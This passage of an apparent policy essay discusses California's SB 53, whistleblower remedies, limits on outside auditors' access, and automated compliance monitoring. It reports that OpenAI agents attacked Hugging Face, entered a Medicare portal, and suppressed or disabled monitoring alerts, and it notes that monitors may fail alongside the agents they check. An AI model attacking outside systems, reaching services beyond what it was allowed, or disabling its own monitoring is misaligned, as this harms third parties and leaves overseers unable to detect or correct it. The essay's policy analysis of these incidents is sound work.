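The remedies are also limited. A whistleblower who sues under SB 53 can obtain a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). For someone with valuable shares in an AI company, these may not make up for a ruined career. Still, AI employees seem unusually willing to speak. More than 1,000 from leading companies signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reports. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous whistleblower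 channel since November 2025.

### Auditors and their terms of access

SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. An early version of SB 53 also required them, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators then removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 still requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how much those assessors were involved in assessing each new model, but a developer can comply by reporting that it hardly used any.

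The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the value and limits of a voluntary audit. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' behaviour, and they published embarrassing findings. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The groups also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. With these restrictions, they couldn't judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

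In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when plants could no longer choose or pay them. An AI audit law could likewise assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, but it would also have to guarantee them access. An independent engineer can re-measure a factory's emissions at the chimney, whereas an AI auditor needs logs, unreleased models and staff time, all of which the developer controls.

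On 18 November 2026, two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for new AI legislation. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models. Until then, officials who receive risk summaries will have little to compare them with.

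### Could AI do the compliance work?

Some advocates of AI regulation expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. An AI system could draft risk reports, compare a developer's practices with its framework, and search millions of lines of activity logs for signs of an incident. One proposal is to pass a strict duty now but delay its start until automated tools can meet it below a set cost. On the deterrence view, cheaper compliance should reduce evasion even if fines and inspections don't increase.

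For incident reporting, though, paperwork is the smaller cost. Using AI to complete California's short form in a second would save perhaps a few hours of a lawyer's time, but it wouldn't reduce the $20 million that bad publicity and delay cost in the example. Automation should be more useful for long documents such as safety frameworks, and for smaller developers that can't afford a compliance department.

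Automated monitoring could help most with late detection. OpenAI took about two months to learn that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and by its own account it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Automated monitoring might have caught both within hours. But the monitors have to work on agents that may try to defeat them. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If developers use the same kind of model to do the work and to check it, the worker and the checker may fail together.

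A developer with better monitors would also have more incidents to report. If each report exposes it to blame and its competitors' monitoring is poor, it will look like the most dangerous company in the industry. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every large developer to meet the same minimum standard of monitoring, and by treating a high number of reports of minor incidents as a sign that the system works.
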